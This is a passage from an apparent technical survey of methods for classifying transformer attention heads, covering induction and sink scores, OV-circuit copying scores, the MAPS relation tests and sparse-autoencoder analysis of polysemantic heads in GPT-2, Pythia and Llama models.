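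If a head passes two tests, a further rule is needed to choose its label. One option is to use the higher raw score, which makes the invented head above a first-token head, since it scores 0.58 for first-token attention and 0.50 for induction. Another is to divide each score by its threshold first. With thresholds of 0.30 for first-token attention and 0.15 for induction, the results are 1.9 and 3.3, so the head is labelled an induction head. Under this second rule, the thresholds affect which label such a head gets as well as which tests it passes.

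### How stable the labels are

The most useful figures on stability come from *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which mainly investigated whether models use different circuits for common and rare words. It tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and 1,088 heads in total. Each prompt contained five words, then a target word, ten filler words and the same five words again, and the model had to predict the target. The words came from one of four frequency bands, or from a control set sampled according to how often each word occurs. The study made three independent draws for each of these five conditions, extracted 75 circuits across the five models, and used head labels to describe what the circuits contained.

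The labels depend only on attention from the final position, where the model makes its prediction. The thresholds were 0.30 for the first token, 0.20 for the previous token and 0.15 for induction. Each score was divided by its threshold, and the highest result counted as a clear winner if it was at least 1.5 times the next highest. A head with no clear winner was labelled diffuse if its attention had an entropy of at least 3 bits, the entropy of attention spread evenly over eight tokens. If the entropy was lower, the highest score decided the label as long as it passed its threshold. Otherwise, the head was also labelled diffuse.

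| Model | Heads | First-token (sink) | Diffuse | Previous-token | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 48 | 35.4% | 35.4% | 22.9% | 6.2% |
| Pythia-160m | 144 | 56.9% | 25.7% | 13.9% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410m | 384 | 62.8% | 28.9% | 6.2% | 2.1% |
| Pythia-1b | 128 | 56.2% | 32.0% | 8.6% | 3.1% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 384 | 67.2% | 26.6% | 4.4% | 1.8% |

Bayat Makou and colleagues state in their text that 35 to 63% of heads are first-token heads, which they call sink heads, but their breakdown by model, given here, goes as high as 67%.

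Halving or doubling all three thresholds together changed between 7% and 35% of the labels. Scaling them by the same factor leaves the ratios between the scores unchanged, so heads could move into or out of the diffuse class, but a sink head could not become a previous-token head. Changing the thresholds separately could change more labels.

When we drew different words of the same kind for the test, 77 to 87% of heads kept the same label. This overstates how stable the labels are, because most heads fall into two large classes and many labels would match by chance. Two sets of labels assigned at random in the proportions above would agree on about 31% of heads in the smallest model and 52% in the largest.

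Conclusions about groups of heads were more robust. Among the heads that take part in the connections common to all five conditions, sink heads were significantly under-represented at every threshold setting in every model. Previous-token heads were over-represented in all 25 combinations of model and setting, and significantly so in 20. Thresholded scores are good enough to compare groups of heads, but a single score near its threshold isn't enough to label an individual head reliably.

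The choice of target position also had a large effect. Bayat Makou and colleagues' induction score measures attention to the earlier copy of the current token, which is the duplicate-token position in the table of scores above. By this measure, about 27 of the 1,088 heads count as induction heads. When they measured attention to the token after that copy, where an induction head should attend, 100 heads passed the same threshold of 0.15. The two classifications still agree for 86.9% of heads, mainly because most heads are sink heads or diffuse under both. Comparing counts of "induction heads" between papers therefore requires checking which position each paper used.

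### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that draws a large share of attention regardless of the text. Sink heads attend mainly to this token. The effect is strong enough to distort every other score. In Pythia-1.4b, the average head gives 49% of its attention to the first token when the model makes its prediction.

Induction heads attend to the first token too. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research ran a replication that Olsson and colleagues published among the comments on their paper. He replaced the attention of heads in two-layer models with idealised patterns and measured how much of the performance lost by ablating each head the pattern recovered. For a previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token recovered 99%. For an induction head, he had to use a pattern that attends to the first token as well as to exact matches, which recovered about 65%,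 and adding matches on two consecutive tokens recovered another 10%. The previous-token score therefore captures nearly all of what previous-token heads do, at least in these small models, but an exact-match induction score misses a good part of what induction heads do.

An induction head tested on text without repeats will look like a sink head. This can happen even on repeated text if the test measures attention to the wrong position. In the last row of the invented example, the head puts 0.4 of its attention on the start token, 0.4 on the induction target and 0.1 on the earlier "ten". Under the rule used for the Pythia models, measuring attention to the induction target gives an induction score of 2.7 and a first-token score of 1.3, so the rule classifies the head as an induction head. Measuring attention to the earlier "ten" instead gives an induction score of only 0.7, so the rule classifies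 the same head as a sink head.

One remedy is to count attention by how much it moves. A head can put a lot of attention on the first token and still write little, because the value vector there (the stream vector after multiplication by $W_V$) is often short. Feucht and colleagues multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position and rescale the row to sum to one:

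$$\tilde{A}_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}\,\lVert v_j \rVert}{\sum_k A_{ik}\,\lVert v_k \rVert}$$

If the start token's value vector in the example were a tenth as long as the others, the correction would raise the induction score from 0.50 to 0.71 and lower the first-token score over the second copy from 0.33 to 0.05. The correction adds little computation, since the model computes the value vectors anyway, but it makes the scores depend on those vectors as well as on attention.

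### L3H0 and the Bloom-filter test

Balogh's four heads in GPT-2 small were L0H1, L0H5, L1H11 and L3H0. He compared them to a Bloom filter, a data structure that tests whether an item belongs to a set. A Bloom filter never misses a member, but it sometimes gives false positives, and these become more common as the set grows. L3H0 seemed to be the best example, because its false positives rose with the number of different tokens in the text and closely fitted the theoretical curve ($R^2$ = 0.99).

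The texts with more distinct tokens were also longer, so Balogh repeated the test with the length fixed at 200 tokens and between 5 and 180 distinct ones. L3H0 now gave a false alarm for every new token, regardless of the number of distinct tokens, so its earlier curve had come from text length. L1H11 still behaved like a small filter that fills up quickly, with 63% false alarms at 5 distinct tokens and 100% from 50 onwards. L0H1 and L0H5 never exceeded 4%. Balogh reclassified L3H0 as a "prefix-attention" head, one that attends to all earlier content whether or not the current token has occurred before.

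The control rules out the Bloom-filter account of L3H0, but it is weak evidence for the new label. The test counts a false alarm when a new token gives more than 0.1 of its attention to the earlier text. A token's attention weights must sum to 1, so this threshold is easy to exceed. The control heads L5H5 and L6H9, both well-supported induction heads, also had false-alarm rates of 100%. If the earlier text includes the first token, any head that attends to that token when there is no match will fail the test.

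Balogh's other results fit that explanation better than they fit indiscriminate attention. L3H0's selectivity was 51 on template sentences and 15 on Wikipedia passages. A head that attended evenly to everything would score about 1, and control heads averaged 0.6 on the Wikipedia passages. L3H0's response to a new word also weakened as that word became less similar to the earlier one, and the false alarms in those sentences disappeared at a cosine similarity of 0.4 (1 means the words' embeddings point in the same direction).

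Findings also conflict on how strongly L3H0 attends to duplicates. Balogh ranks it 50th of 144 on a duplicate-token score, whereas Wang and colleagues found that it pays strong attention to an earlier occurrence of the current token. *Weights Read and Write Features* supports Wang and colleagues' label. It splits weight matrices into small components and found one in L3H0 that writes a signal for a duplicated name. Given this and the path patching on IOI prompts, "duplicate-token head" is still the better label. Balogh's result is a reason to test with text of constant length, and to ask how a control would affect heads whose roles are already known.

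Some heads with high scores also aren't part of the IOI circuit. L0H5 comes first in Balogh's duplicate-token ranking but isn't among the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit. Using standard attention tests, Balogh found 16 induction heads and 11 previous-token heads in GPT-2 small, while the circuit contains four induction heads and two previous-token heads. The extra heads may well attend as their labels imply, but attention alone doesn't show that any later head uses what they write.

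### Types that the scores merge or miss

Some heads do a kind of induction that the standard score wasn't designed to detect. Suppose a text contains "the windowpane", split into the tokens "the", "window", "p" and "ane", and the model later reaches "the" again. An ordinary induction head attends to "window", the token after the first "the". Feucht and colleagues found other heads that attend to "ane", the last token of the word, where models tend to gather information about the word as a whole. They call these concept induction heads and call the ordinary kind token induction heads.

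They measured the difference in four models of about seven to eight billion parameters, including Llama-2-7b. Their next-token matching score is the usual induction score with value-weighted attention. For the other score, they placed a name or phrase *c* of *m* tokens after a sequence of random tokens and then repeated the random tokens. With $x'_n$ as the last repeated token and *C* as the set of phrases,

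$$\text{last-token matching} = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} \tilde{A}[x'_n,\, c_m]$$

When a word is a single token, its next token and last token are the same, so no attention score can separate the two types. Standard tests on random tokens miss the distinction because they contain no multi-token words.

Feucht and colleagues checked the scores against activation patching. They counted a head as a token copier if its output raised the probability of the next random token, and as a concept copier if it raised the probability of a phrase's second token before the first had appeared. In Llama-2-7b, next-token matching correlated with token copying at r = 0.63, and last-token matching correlated with concept copying at r = 0.44. Where heads attend therefore explains only about 40% and 19% of the variation in what they copy. The two types of head still seem distinct, since ablating concept copiers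 mainly harmed translation and similar tasks, while ablating token copiers made the model worse at copying nonsense.

Some heads score on both the next-token and last-token measures. L11H2 is the third-strongest token copier in Llama-2-7b and also attends to the ends of words. L13H23 is a concept copier with a next-token score of about 0.20, high enough to be labelled an ordinary induction head at a threshold of 0.15. Last-token scores tend to be lower because attention spreads over the tokens of a word, so using one threshold for both types would miss more of the concept heads.

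Other heads match things that share no tokens. HeadVis's induction score, computed on ordinary text, counts only literal repeats. Luger and colleagues found that early-layer induction heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 mostly copy literally, while those in middle layers often do "fuzzy" induction. (Wang and colleagues used "fuzzy" for heads that spread their attention over several tokens.) One fuzzy induction head matches rhymes. At "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream", which ends an earlier line with the same vowel sound, and promotes a line break as the next token. Others match words across languages, antonyms, "aunt" with "uncle", or the first items of two lists.

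To see what the rhyming head was matching, Luger and colleagues broke its attention score into contributions from learned features, which are directions in the model's activations that correspond to recognisable properties of text. The main contribution came from one feature for the vowel sound at the end of a line and another for a line break after such a sound. The head then copied the line break, as a literal induction head would. It differs only in how it matches, so an exact-match attention score will miss it however low the threshold. A researcher could write a score for rhymes, but only after discovering that the head responds to them.

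Sometimes even the attended token is uninformative. Luger and colleagues studied a middle-layer head that attends to places that don't match the others in a passage. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, though one of them wasn't. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. The pattern was harder to see on real text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated word, "a", with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had written information about Zambia at the position of "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight dropped to 0.08. A score defined by tokens and positions would not distinguish the original attention to "a" from noise.

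## Reading what a head copies or suppresses from its weights

Two heads can attend to the same word but have opposite effects on its logit. In the IOI circuit, for example, the name mover L9H9 raises the logit of the name it attends to, while the negative name mover L10H7 lowers it. This difference comes from their OV circuits, which are fixed matrices, so researchers can look for it without running the model.

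### From an OV circuit to a table of tokens

The vectors that an OV circuit reads and writes mean little to a reader. Elhage and colleagues made the circuit readable by multiplying it on both sides. The embedding matrix $W_E$, which turns a token into its vector, goes before it, and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ goes after it:

$$M = W_U\, W_{OV}\, W_E \qquad (50{,}257 \times 768)(768 \times 768)(768 \times 50{,}257)$$

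The result has one value for each pair of tokens in the vocabulary, or about 2.5 billion entries. Each entry is the amount by which the head would change one token's logit if it attended only to the other token.

Suppose a model has only three tokens and a residual stream of two numbers. The vectors are (2, 1) for "Mary", (2, −1) for "John" and (−2, 0) for "store". The first number separates names from other words, and the second separates the two names. The unembedding uses the same vectors, as it does in GPT-2. If a head's OV matrix is the identity, the head writes what it reads, and each entry of *M* is the dot product of two token vectors. The entry for "Mary" and "John" is 2 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 3. A second head, whose OV matrix is minus the identity, has the same entries with the signs reversed. In the table below, each row is an attended token and each column is a token whose logit changes,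 so the table is *M* transposed.

| Attended token | Copying head: Mary | John | store | Suppressing head: Mary | John | store |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | +5 | +3 | −4 | −5 | −3 | +4 |
| John | +3 | +5 | −4 | −3 | −5 | +4 |
| store | −4 | −4 | +4 | +4 | +4 | −4 |

When the copying head attends only to "Mary", it raises the logit for "Mary" by 5 and the logit for "John" by 3, because the two vectors are similar. It therefore adds 2 to the logit difference in favour of "Mary". This contribution depends on attention. If the head gives 0.9 of its attention to "Mary" and 0.1 to "John", the difference is 1.6 in favour of "Mary". If those attention weights are swapped, it is 1.6 in favour of "John".

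The table also does not include the token at which the head writes. Elhage and colleagues found odd side effects of this in one-layer models. A head that uses "keep" to promote both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) measures how much of each token's unembedding vector lies in the subspace that a head reads from or writes to. This measure is a length, which can't be negative, so it identifies the tokens a head deals with but not whether the head promotes or suppresses them.

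### The eigenvalue copying score

Nobody can read 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues looked for a single number that would indicate copying. They used eigenvalues. If *M* multiplied by some combination of tokens gives the same combination scaled by a number λ, then λ is an eigenvalue. A positive λ means that the tokens in that combination raise their own logits as a group. The copying score compares the eigenvalues' sum with the sum of their sizes:

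$$\text{copying score} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

The score runs from −1 to 1. Random weights give about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, so their score is near zero. The calculation takes little compute even though the table is large, because the non-zero eigenvalues of $W_U W_O W_V W_E$ are the same as those of $W_V W_E W_U W_O$, which is only 64 × 64.

The toy copying head has eigenvalues 12, 2 and 0, so it scores 1. The suppressing head scores −1. The eigenvalue 12 corresponds to the contrast between the two names and "store", and the eigenvalue 2 corresponds to the contrast between "Mary" and "John".

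Elhage and colleagues used this measure to find that 10 of 12 heads in a one-layer model copy, which agreed with what they saw when they inspected the tables by hand. In their two-layer model, every induction head had strongly positive eigenvalues in its OV circuit. They still called the score imperfect, and small examples show why.

The eigenvalue score doesn't show what a head copies. If the toy head ignored the second number in the stream, its eigenvalues would be 12, 0 and 0, and it would still score 1. But it would raise "Mary" and "John" equally whichever it attended to, so it couldn't help the model choose between them. Similarly, in slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose a pronoun or conjugate a verb.

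Positive eigenvalues also only show copying on average. For example, in a two-token table, attending to "Mary" might change the logits of "Mary" and "John" by +4 and −3, while attending to "John" changes them by +2 and −1. The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the score is the maximum of 1, yet attending to "John" makes "John" less likely and "Mary" more likely.

Finally, the score measures only copying. A head that maps "France" to "Paris" and does nothing else has an eigenvalue of zero for that mapping, however strong it is. Elhage and colleagues mention a more direct alternative, counting how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's, or at least has its own logit among the *k* it raises most. The copy score that Wang and colleagues used for name movers is such a count, with *k* = 5. The same count works for pairs of different tokens.

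### What early MLP layers do to the table

Elhage and colleagues derived the table for models with one attention layer and no MLPs, where heads read token embeddings directly. L9H9 reads the residual stream after nine layers of attention and MLPs have added their outputs to it. MLPs are nonlinear, so they can't be folded into the matrix product.

The usual correction is to pass each token's embedding through the first MLP and use the result in place of $W_E$. This still requires no input text, because the MLP processes each position separately. The correction matters in GPT-2 small, which fails the IOI task without its first MLP. Wang and colleagues' copy score starts from the residual stream of actual sentences, so it also reflects whatever the first attention layer adds.

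How much the correction helps depends on the model. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) applied it in five models but not in Llama-3.1 70B, where they got better results without it. They also left it out for layer 0 heads in every model, since these act before the first MLP. No version of the table includes later MLPs. Researchers using different versions can get different tables for the same head, so a score needs a note of which version it came from.

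### MAPS: scoring a head for a chosen relation

Elhelo and Geva call their method MAPS, for Mapping Attention head ParameterS. It tests whether a head implements a relation between words, such as a country and its capital. It works as follows:

1. Build the head's table *M*, with the first-MLP correction where it applies.
2. List word pairs (*s*, *t*) that express the relation, such as "Chile" and "Santiago". Keep only pairs in which both words are single tokens.
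3. For each pair, look up the row for *s* and check whether *t* is among its *k* highest entries.
4. Take the share of pairs that pass. This is the relation score:

$$\phi_R(M) = \frac{1}{|D_R|} \sum_{(s,t) \in D_R} \mathbb{1}\left[t \in \text{top}_k(m_s)\right]$$

5. Classify the head as implementing the relation if the score is at least 0.15.

Here $D_R$ is the list of pairs and $m_s$ is the row for *s*. For name copying, *s* and *t* are the same name. To test for suppression, MAPS reverses the sign of the row, so the tokens the head suppresses most rank highest.

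Elhelo and Geva tested 20 relations in six models. For GPT-2's vocabulary, they used *k* = 1 for copying and *k* = 10 for most other relations. They raised these to 3 and 25 for Llama-3.1, because its vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens often has several versions of the same word. GPT-2's vocabulary yields 43 country–capital pairs and 132 names, so a head counts as a capital head if it ranks the right capital in the top ten for at least 7 countries, and as a name copier if it ranks the right name first for at least 20 names.

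They chose the 15% threshold partly by comparing trained heads with random matrices whose weights had the same average and spread. In five of the models, no random matrix passed. In GPT-2 xl, the largest GPT-2 model, 5 random matrices passed, compared with 250 of the 1,200 trained heads, so chance explains few of the classifications.

That comparison does not rule out another way to score high. The relation from nouns to pronouns has only a few possible answers, so a head that promoted "he", "she", "it" and "they" for every input token would score 100% without relating any noun to its own pronoun. Detecting such a head requires looking at its whole table.

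### Input skewness and output space size

Elhelo and Geva propose two measures that describe a head's table in general and need no list of pairs. One measures how broad the head's operation is on the input side, and the other measures this on the output side.

Input skewness starts from how strongly the head responds to each token in the vocabulary. With $x_t$ as the vector for token *t*, the response is the length of what the head would write divided by the length of what it reads:

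$$\sigma_t = \frac{\lVert W_{OV}\, x_t \rVert}{\lVert x_t \rVert}$$

Input skewness is the statistical skewness of these ratios over the vocabulary. A high positive value means a few tokens get a much stronger response than the rest.

Output space size is the share of the vocabulary that comes first in at least one row of the table. A head that maps every token to the end-of-text token has an output space of one token, or 0.002% of GPT-2's vocabulary. A head that capitalises every word would cover about 25% of the vocabulary. The head that promotes pronouns regardless of the input token would have a very small output space, so this measure would identify it.

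Elhelo and Geva computed input skewness and output space size for every head in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. Input skewness rises and drops sharply in the early layers, then stays level. Output space size mostly shrinks with depth but increases slightly at the end. They suggest that early heads act on a few particular inputs, while later heads map many inputs to a small set of outputs. They report these trends by layer, not by head type, so it remains untested whether either measure could separate name movers from other late heads.

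The ratio $\sigma_t$ is also useful without a predefined relation. For each head in the same two models, Elhelo and Geva took the 30 tokens with the strongest response, listed the five highest outputs for each, and asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern. It described one for 62% of the 2,224 heads. For example, L16H11 in Pythia 6.9B maps "weeks" to "months", "months" to "year" and "years" to "decade". Human judges checked a sample of 272 heads and agreed with GPT-4o in 80% of cases about whether there was a pattern. In 87% of its errors, GPT-4o described a pattern that the judges couldn't see, so the 62% is probably too high.

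### Checking the scores against the running model

Elhelo and Geva tested the relation scores in two ways. First, they compared the scores with what heads write when the model runs. They put each source word into four short prompts, such as "This is a document about England", and multiplied each head's output at that word by the unembedding matrix. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, lists this multiplication as a standard way to see which names or next-word candidates a head is passing on. They then scored these outputs the same way they had scored the table and correlated the two scores across heads.

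They did this once with each head forced to attend only to the source word and once with its normal attention:

| Model and relation | Attention forced | Attention normal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, name copying | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| GPT-2 xl, name copying | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Pythia 12B, name copying | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, word to last letter | 0.67 | 0.36 |

The first column tests whether the table is still accurate when the head reads a real residual stream instead of an embedding. For name copying it mostly is, so ignoring the MLP layers causes little error there. In the second column, the head can also attend elsewhere, and the correlation is much lower in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 12B. The scores also work fairly well for multi-token words. In 53 of 64 combinations of model and relation, the correlation was at most 0.05 lower than for single-token words.

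In a second, causal test, Elhelo and Geva set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero at the last token and measured how often the model still correctly completed prompts such as "The capital of Chile is". They compared the result with that of removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random.

| Model and relation | Heads above 15% | Heads removed | Accuracy before | After | After removing random heads |
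|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B, country to capital | 31 | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Pythia 12B, name copying | 23 | 150 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| GPT-2 xl, name copying | 71 | 133 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, country to capital | 5 | 19 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, name copying | 3 | 70 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, English to Spanish | 3 | 54 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

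The effects are often large, and many are specific to the relation. Removing the capital heads from Pythia 12B left its accuracy on control tasks almost unchanged (0.89 before and 0.90 after). Other effects are less specific. In GPT-2 xl, removing the heads that map an object to its category ("tiger" to "animal") cut accuracy on that task from 0.71 to 0.32, and on a control task from 0.71 to 0.41. Removing the English-to-Spanish heads from Llama-3.1 8B did no harm.

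The experiment supports the ranking of heads more than the classification of any one head. In Pythia 12B, only 23 heads passed the threshold for name copying, so at least 127 of the 150 that Elhelo and Geva removed failed it. The random heads could also come from any layer, while most relation heads are in the middle and upper layers. Huang argues that an ablation needs controls matched by layer and test data not used to choose the heads, but Elhelo and Geva tested the model on the same word pairs they had used to score the heads.

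### Comparison with the IOI labels

Elhelo and Geva also applied MAPS to all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, which wasn't among the six models in these experiments, and compared the results with Wang and colleagues' labels. MAPS classified all three name movers as copying names and both negative name movers as suppressing them. This agreement is not fully independent confirmation, because Wang and colleagues had already run a very similar test on the same five heads.

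MAPS also classified 21 other heads as name copying. Six of these are backup name movers. It missed the other two backups, which Elhelo and Geva describe as one backup mover and one backup negative mover. The second is presumably L9H7, the only one of the eight that Wang and colleagues found writing negatively. (The paper's main text gives 25, not 21, additional heads in GPT-2 small with "similar operations", and doesn't say which it counts.)

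MAPS found six of the eight backups without damaging the model, which is a good result. Excluding the name movers, it also flagged 15 of the other 133 heads. Together, these results give a score of about 0.82 on the scale that Gong and colleagues used, where guessing gives 0.5. The best measure they tried on the intact model scored 0.665. The comparison is rough, but the difference makes sense because a backup head's ability to copy names is in its weights whether or not the model is using it. MAPS can't distinguish the six backups from the 15 other heads that passed the same test.

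Each of the five name movers and negative name movers also implements many other relations, so a name mover's label describes only part of what the head's weights can do. With a threshold as low as 15%, one head can easily qualify for several relations.

The results were similar in GPT-2 medium. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* had identified mover heads by path patching. Elhelo and Geva excluded five of these because they found no explanation for the heads' labels, and MAPS classified all the others as name-copying heads. It also found 31 more heads that copy names. MAPS recovered every head that the earlier work had linked to capital cities and added 15 more.

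### False positives, or copiers the task never used?

MAPS flagged 24 heads in GPT-2 small, including three name movers and six backup name movers. That result looks poor if MAPS is a test for name movers, but the other 15 heads do seem to copy names. When Elhelo and Geva forced those heads to attend to a name, the names they promoted closely matched their scores (r = 0.94).

Whether these heads attend to the name varies with the prompt. L8H11 has a name-copying score of 0.88 in the table, but its output scored only 0.23 on "This is a document about" followed by a name. It scored 0.92 on a prompt that listed "John" and "Donna", each repeated after an arrow, and then gave a new name and an arrow. The weights were the same in both cases, and the head's QK circuit and the context determined how much it copied.

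So these heads do copy names when they attend to them, but they are false positives if the goal is to find heads that move names in the IOI task. It is still unknown whether L8H11 is a name mover on some other task. Its output on the arrow prompt promotes the right name, but other heads may promote it too, and Elhelo and Geva didn't ablate L8H11 on that prompt to see whether the answer depended on it. Until someone does, "name-copying head" is a safer description than "name mover".

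Suppression needs the same care, because a table full of negative entries doesn't always mean that a head opposes a prediction. Other work gives good support for suppression by L10H7 and L11H10. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025), which analyzes OV matrices through their singular vectors, singles out these two heads because earlier studies linked them to recalling a fact over copying a word from the prompt. However, Elhage and colleagues noticed other heads with large negative eigenvalues that attend mainly to the current token, and suggested that they delete information from the residual stream to make room for more. Such a head could be mistaken for a negative name mover if only its OV circuit were examined.

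The table reveals little about heads whose output is meant for other heads. S-inhibition heads mostly write information about the position of the repeated name, which no list of word pairs can express because a position isn't a token. The same is true of the position signal from the duplicate-token heads. MAPS also classifies few heads in early layers. Elhelo and Geva think this is because these heads compute general features that later layers use and that don't translate directly into output tokens.

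## Measuring polysemanticity: how many jobs a head does

Elhelo and Geva found that the weights of each name mover in GPT-2 small implement many relations besides copying names. Researchers call a head polysemantic if it does several unrelated jobs in different contexts, and monosemantic if it does only one. Most labels come from a single task, so a polysemantic head may be named for only one of its jobs. The number of jobs could itself be a structural measure. If S-inhibition heads usually did many jobs and name movers did few, counting jobs would help to tell them apart. Any such count needs a rule for deciding whether two behaviors are separate jobs.

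### Two heads with several jobs

One well-documented case of a polysemantic head is L1H4, in a small model with four attention layers and no MLPs. While working out how this model completes descriptions of Python functions, researchers noticed that L1H4 acted as an induction head in some parts of a prompt, while in other parts of the same prompt it attended to the last few tokens, like a loose version of a previous-token head.

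They then took 5,000 prompts from the model's training data and sorted about 5 million rows of L1H4's attention pattern, where each row shows how the head attends from one position. They assigned a row to a category if one simple behaviour, or a mix of several, explained at least 95% of its attention. The most common behaviour was attending to the last few tokens. The second most common was attending only to the markers at the start and end of the text, which the researchers counted as inactivity.

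Many rows fitted no category, including about 87% of those for a line break followed by three or seven spaces. The researchers think that in most of these rows the head consistently attends from one line break to another with a deeper indentation, a behaviour their categories didn't cover.

To test whether the behaviours mattered, they forced the head to attend only to the first token at the position where it showed each behaviour. They then measured how often the model still ranked the right next token first, and how much probability it gave that token:

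| Behaviour of L1H4 | Prompts | Right token first: before | After | Mean probability: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% | 25% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Attending to a deeper indentation | 50 | 100% | 4% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Attending to the last few tokens | 50 | 100% | 80% | 0.87 | 0.40 |

In the induction prompts, doing the same at any other position lowered the correct token's probability by less than 5 percentage points. L1H4 therefore does at least three things that help the model, each with its own attention pattern, and a standard induction score would detect only one of them.

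Sorting attention patterns doesn't require a task, but it can only count behaviours that somebody has defined. It also ignores what the head writes, so it would put the name mover L9H9 and the negative name mover L10H7 in the same category.

The second case is L12H0 in Pythia-1.4B. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) first identified it from its weights. They tested the head's token table, with the first-MLP correction, on eight ordered lists, including numbers, days, months and letters. A head passes for "Monday" if it raises "Tuesday" more than any other day. It counts as a successor head if it passes for more than half of the tokens in the lists, and L12H0 had the highest score in the model.

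They then looked at what L12H0 does on ordinary text. They took 128 passages of 512 tokens and, at each position, replaced the head's direct contribution to the output with its average. Where this made the model's prediction worse, they sorted the position by these rules:

- **Succession:** one of the five tokens the head attends to most is in an ordered list, and the right next token is its successor.
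- **Acronym:** the right next token is an acronym whose last letter is the first letter of the most-attended token. For example, the head attends to "Defense" and the next token is "OSD".
- **Copying:** the right next token has already occurred and is one of the five most-attended tokens.
- **Greater-than:** the right next token comes later in an ordered list than one of the five most-attended tokens, but the succession rule doesn't apply.

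Succession accounted for 38.2% of the head's total benefit to the model's predictions, and 28.7% fitted none of the rules. Acronyms, copying and greater-than together made up the remaining third or so. Gould and colleagues treat succession and acronyms as two clearly distinct jobs. The successor score did not reveal the acronym job because the ordered lists contain no acronyms.

It is harder to say whether L12H0 has three, four, or more jobs. Its weights favour later items in a list over earlier ones in general, so succession and greater-than may come from the same computation. But the 28.7% that fitted no rule could contain several more jobs.

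### Counting tasks and circuits

A more direct measure is to ablate a head on many tasks and count those where performance falls by more than some threshold. Ablation can make this count too low or too high. Other heads compensate for the loss of the name movers, so IOI might not count as a job for any of the three. Much of the network probably uses the output of early heads such as L0H0, so they could pass the threshold on most tasks.

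Another method is to count the published circuits that include a given head. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* found that GPT-2 medium's circuits for IOI and for the colours of objects share about 78% of their heads. By this count, most heads in either circuit have at least two jobs.

But both tasks require the model to choose one of several words in the prompt and repeat it. A mover head that copies "Mary" in one task and a colour in the other performs the same operation on different words. The overlap is therefore better evidence that the model reuses its heads than that those heads are polysemantic. L1H4's three behaviours, by contrast, involve attending to different things for different reasons.

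The number of tasks counted for a head also depends on which tasks researchers have studied, so it could rise as they publish more circuits, even if the head doesn't change.

### Finding the features a head writes

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) made the most thorough count for GPT-2 small, using a method that doesn't require a list of tasks. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, they trained a sparse autoencoder for each of the model's 12 attention layers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set. These directions are called features, and each ideally corresponds to one recognisable property of the text, such as "this token has occurred before".

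They applied the autoencoder to the results of a layer's 12 heads, joined end to end before the output matrix mixes them. This vector *z* has 12 × 64 = 768 numbers, and the autoencoder approximates it as

$$z \approx b + \sum_i f_i(z)\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature *i*, $f_i(z)$ is how active the feature is, and *b* is a constant. Activity can't be negative and is usually zero. On an average token, between 3 and 21 features are active, depending on the layer.

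Because the heads' results sit side by side in *z*, each direction $d_i$ can be cut into 12 slices, one for each head. The share of feature *i* that belongs to head *k* is the length of that head's slice divided by the total length of all the slices:

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_{j=1}^{12} \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

In a layer with three heads, slices of length 6, 3 and 1 would give shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In a real model, L7H9 has a share of 0.49 in one of its features. The other 11 heads have the remaining 0.51, which is less than 0.05 each if spread evenly, so the feature still belongs mainly to L7H9.

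To find out what a head does, an annotator takes the ten features in which the head has the largest shares. The annotator reads the passages where each feature is most active and checks which earlier tokens contributed to it and which next tokens it promotes. If the ten features have nothing in common, the head probably has several jobs.

This method recovers some known head types. Features that respond to repeated tokens have large slices for L3H0, the duplicate-token head. Features that predict a name from the context belong mainly to L9H9 and L9H6, which are both name movers. Features that suppress an earlier token belong mainly to L10H7.

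The features describe some layers much better than others, and the method is least reliable for the heads that have the best labels. When Kissane and colleagues replaced the attention output of any one layer from 1 to 6 with the autoencoder's approximation, the IOI logit difference hardly changed. In layers 7 and 8, which contain the S-inhibition heads, the same replacement lowered it noticeably. In the last layers, the logit difference rose, but the model's predictions as a whole changed a lot. Kissane and colleagues suspect that features for the negative name movers are missing.

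The shares also depend only on weights, so they don't show how often a head writes a feature. Measuring each head's contribution on real text would be more accurate but would take more computation. The two methods usually rank a head's features similarly, though for some heads, such as L8H5, the top features differ.

### A survey of all 144 heads

One of the authors, Robert Krzyzanowski, inspected the top ten features of every head in GPT-2 small. He sorted the heads as follows:

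| Top ten features | Heads | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| All related | 14 | 9.7% |
| All related, with one or two exceptions | 8 | 5.6% |
| Two clear groups | 4 | 2.8% |
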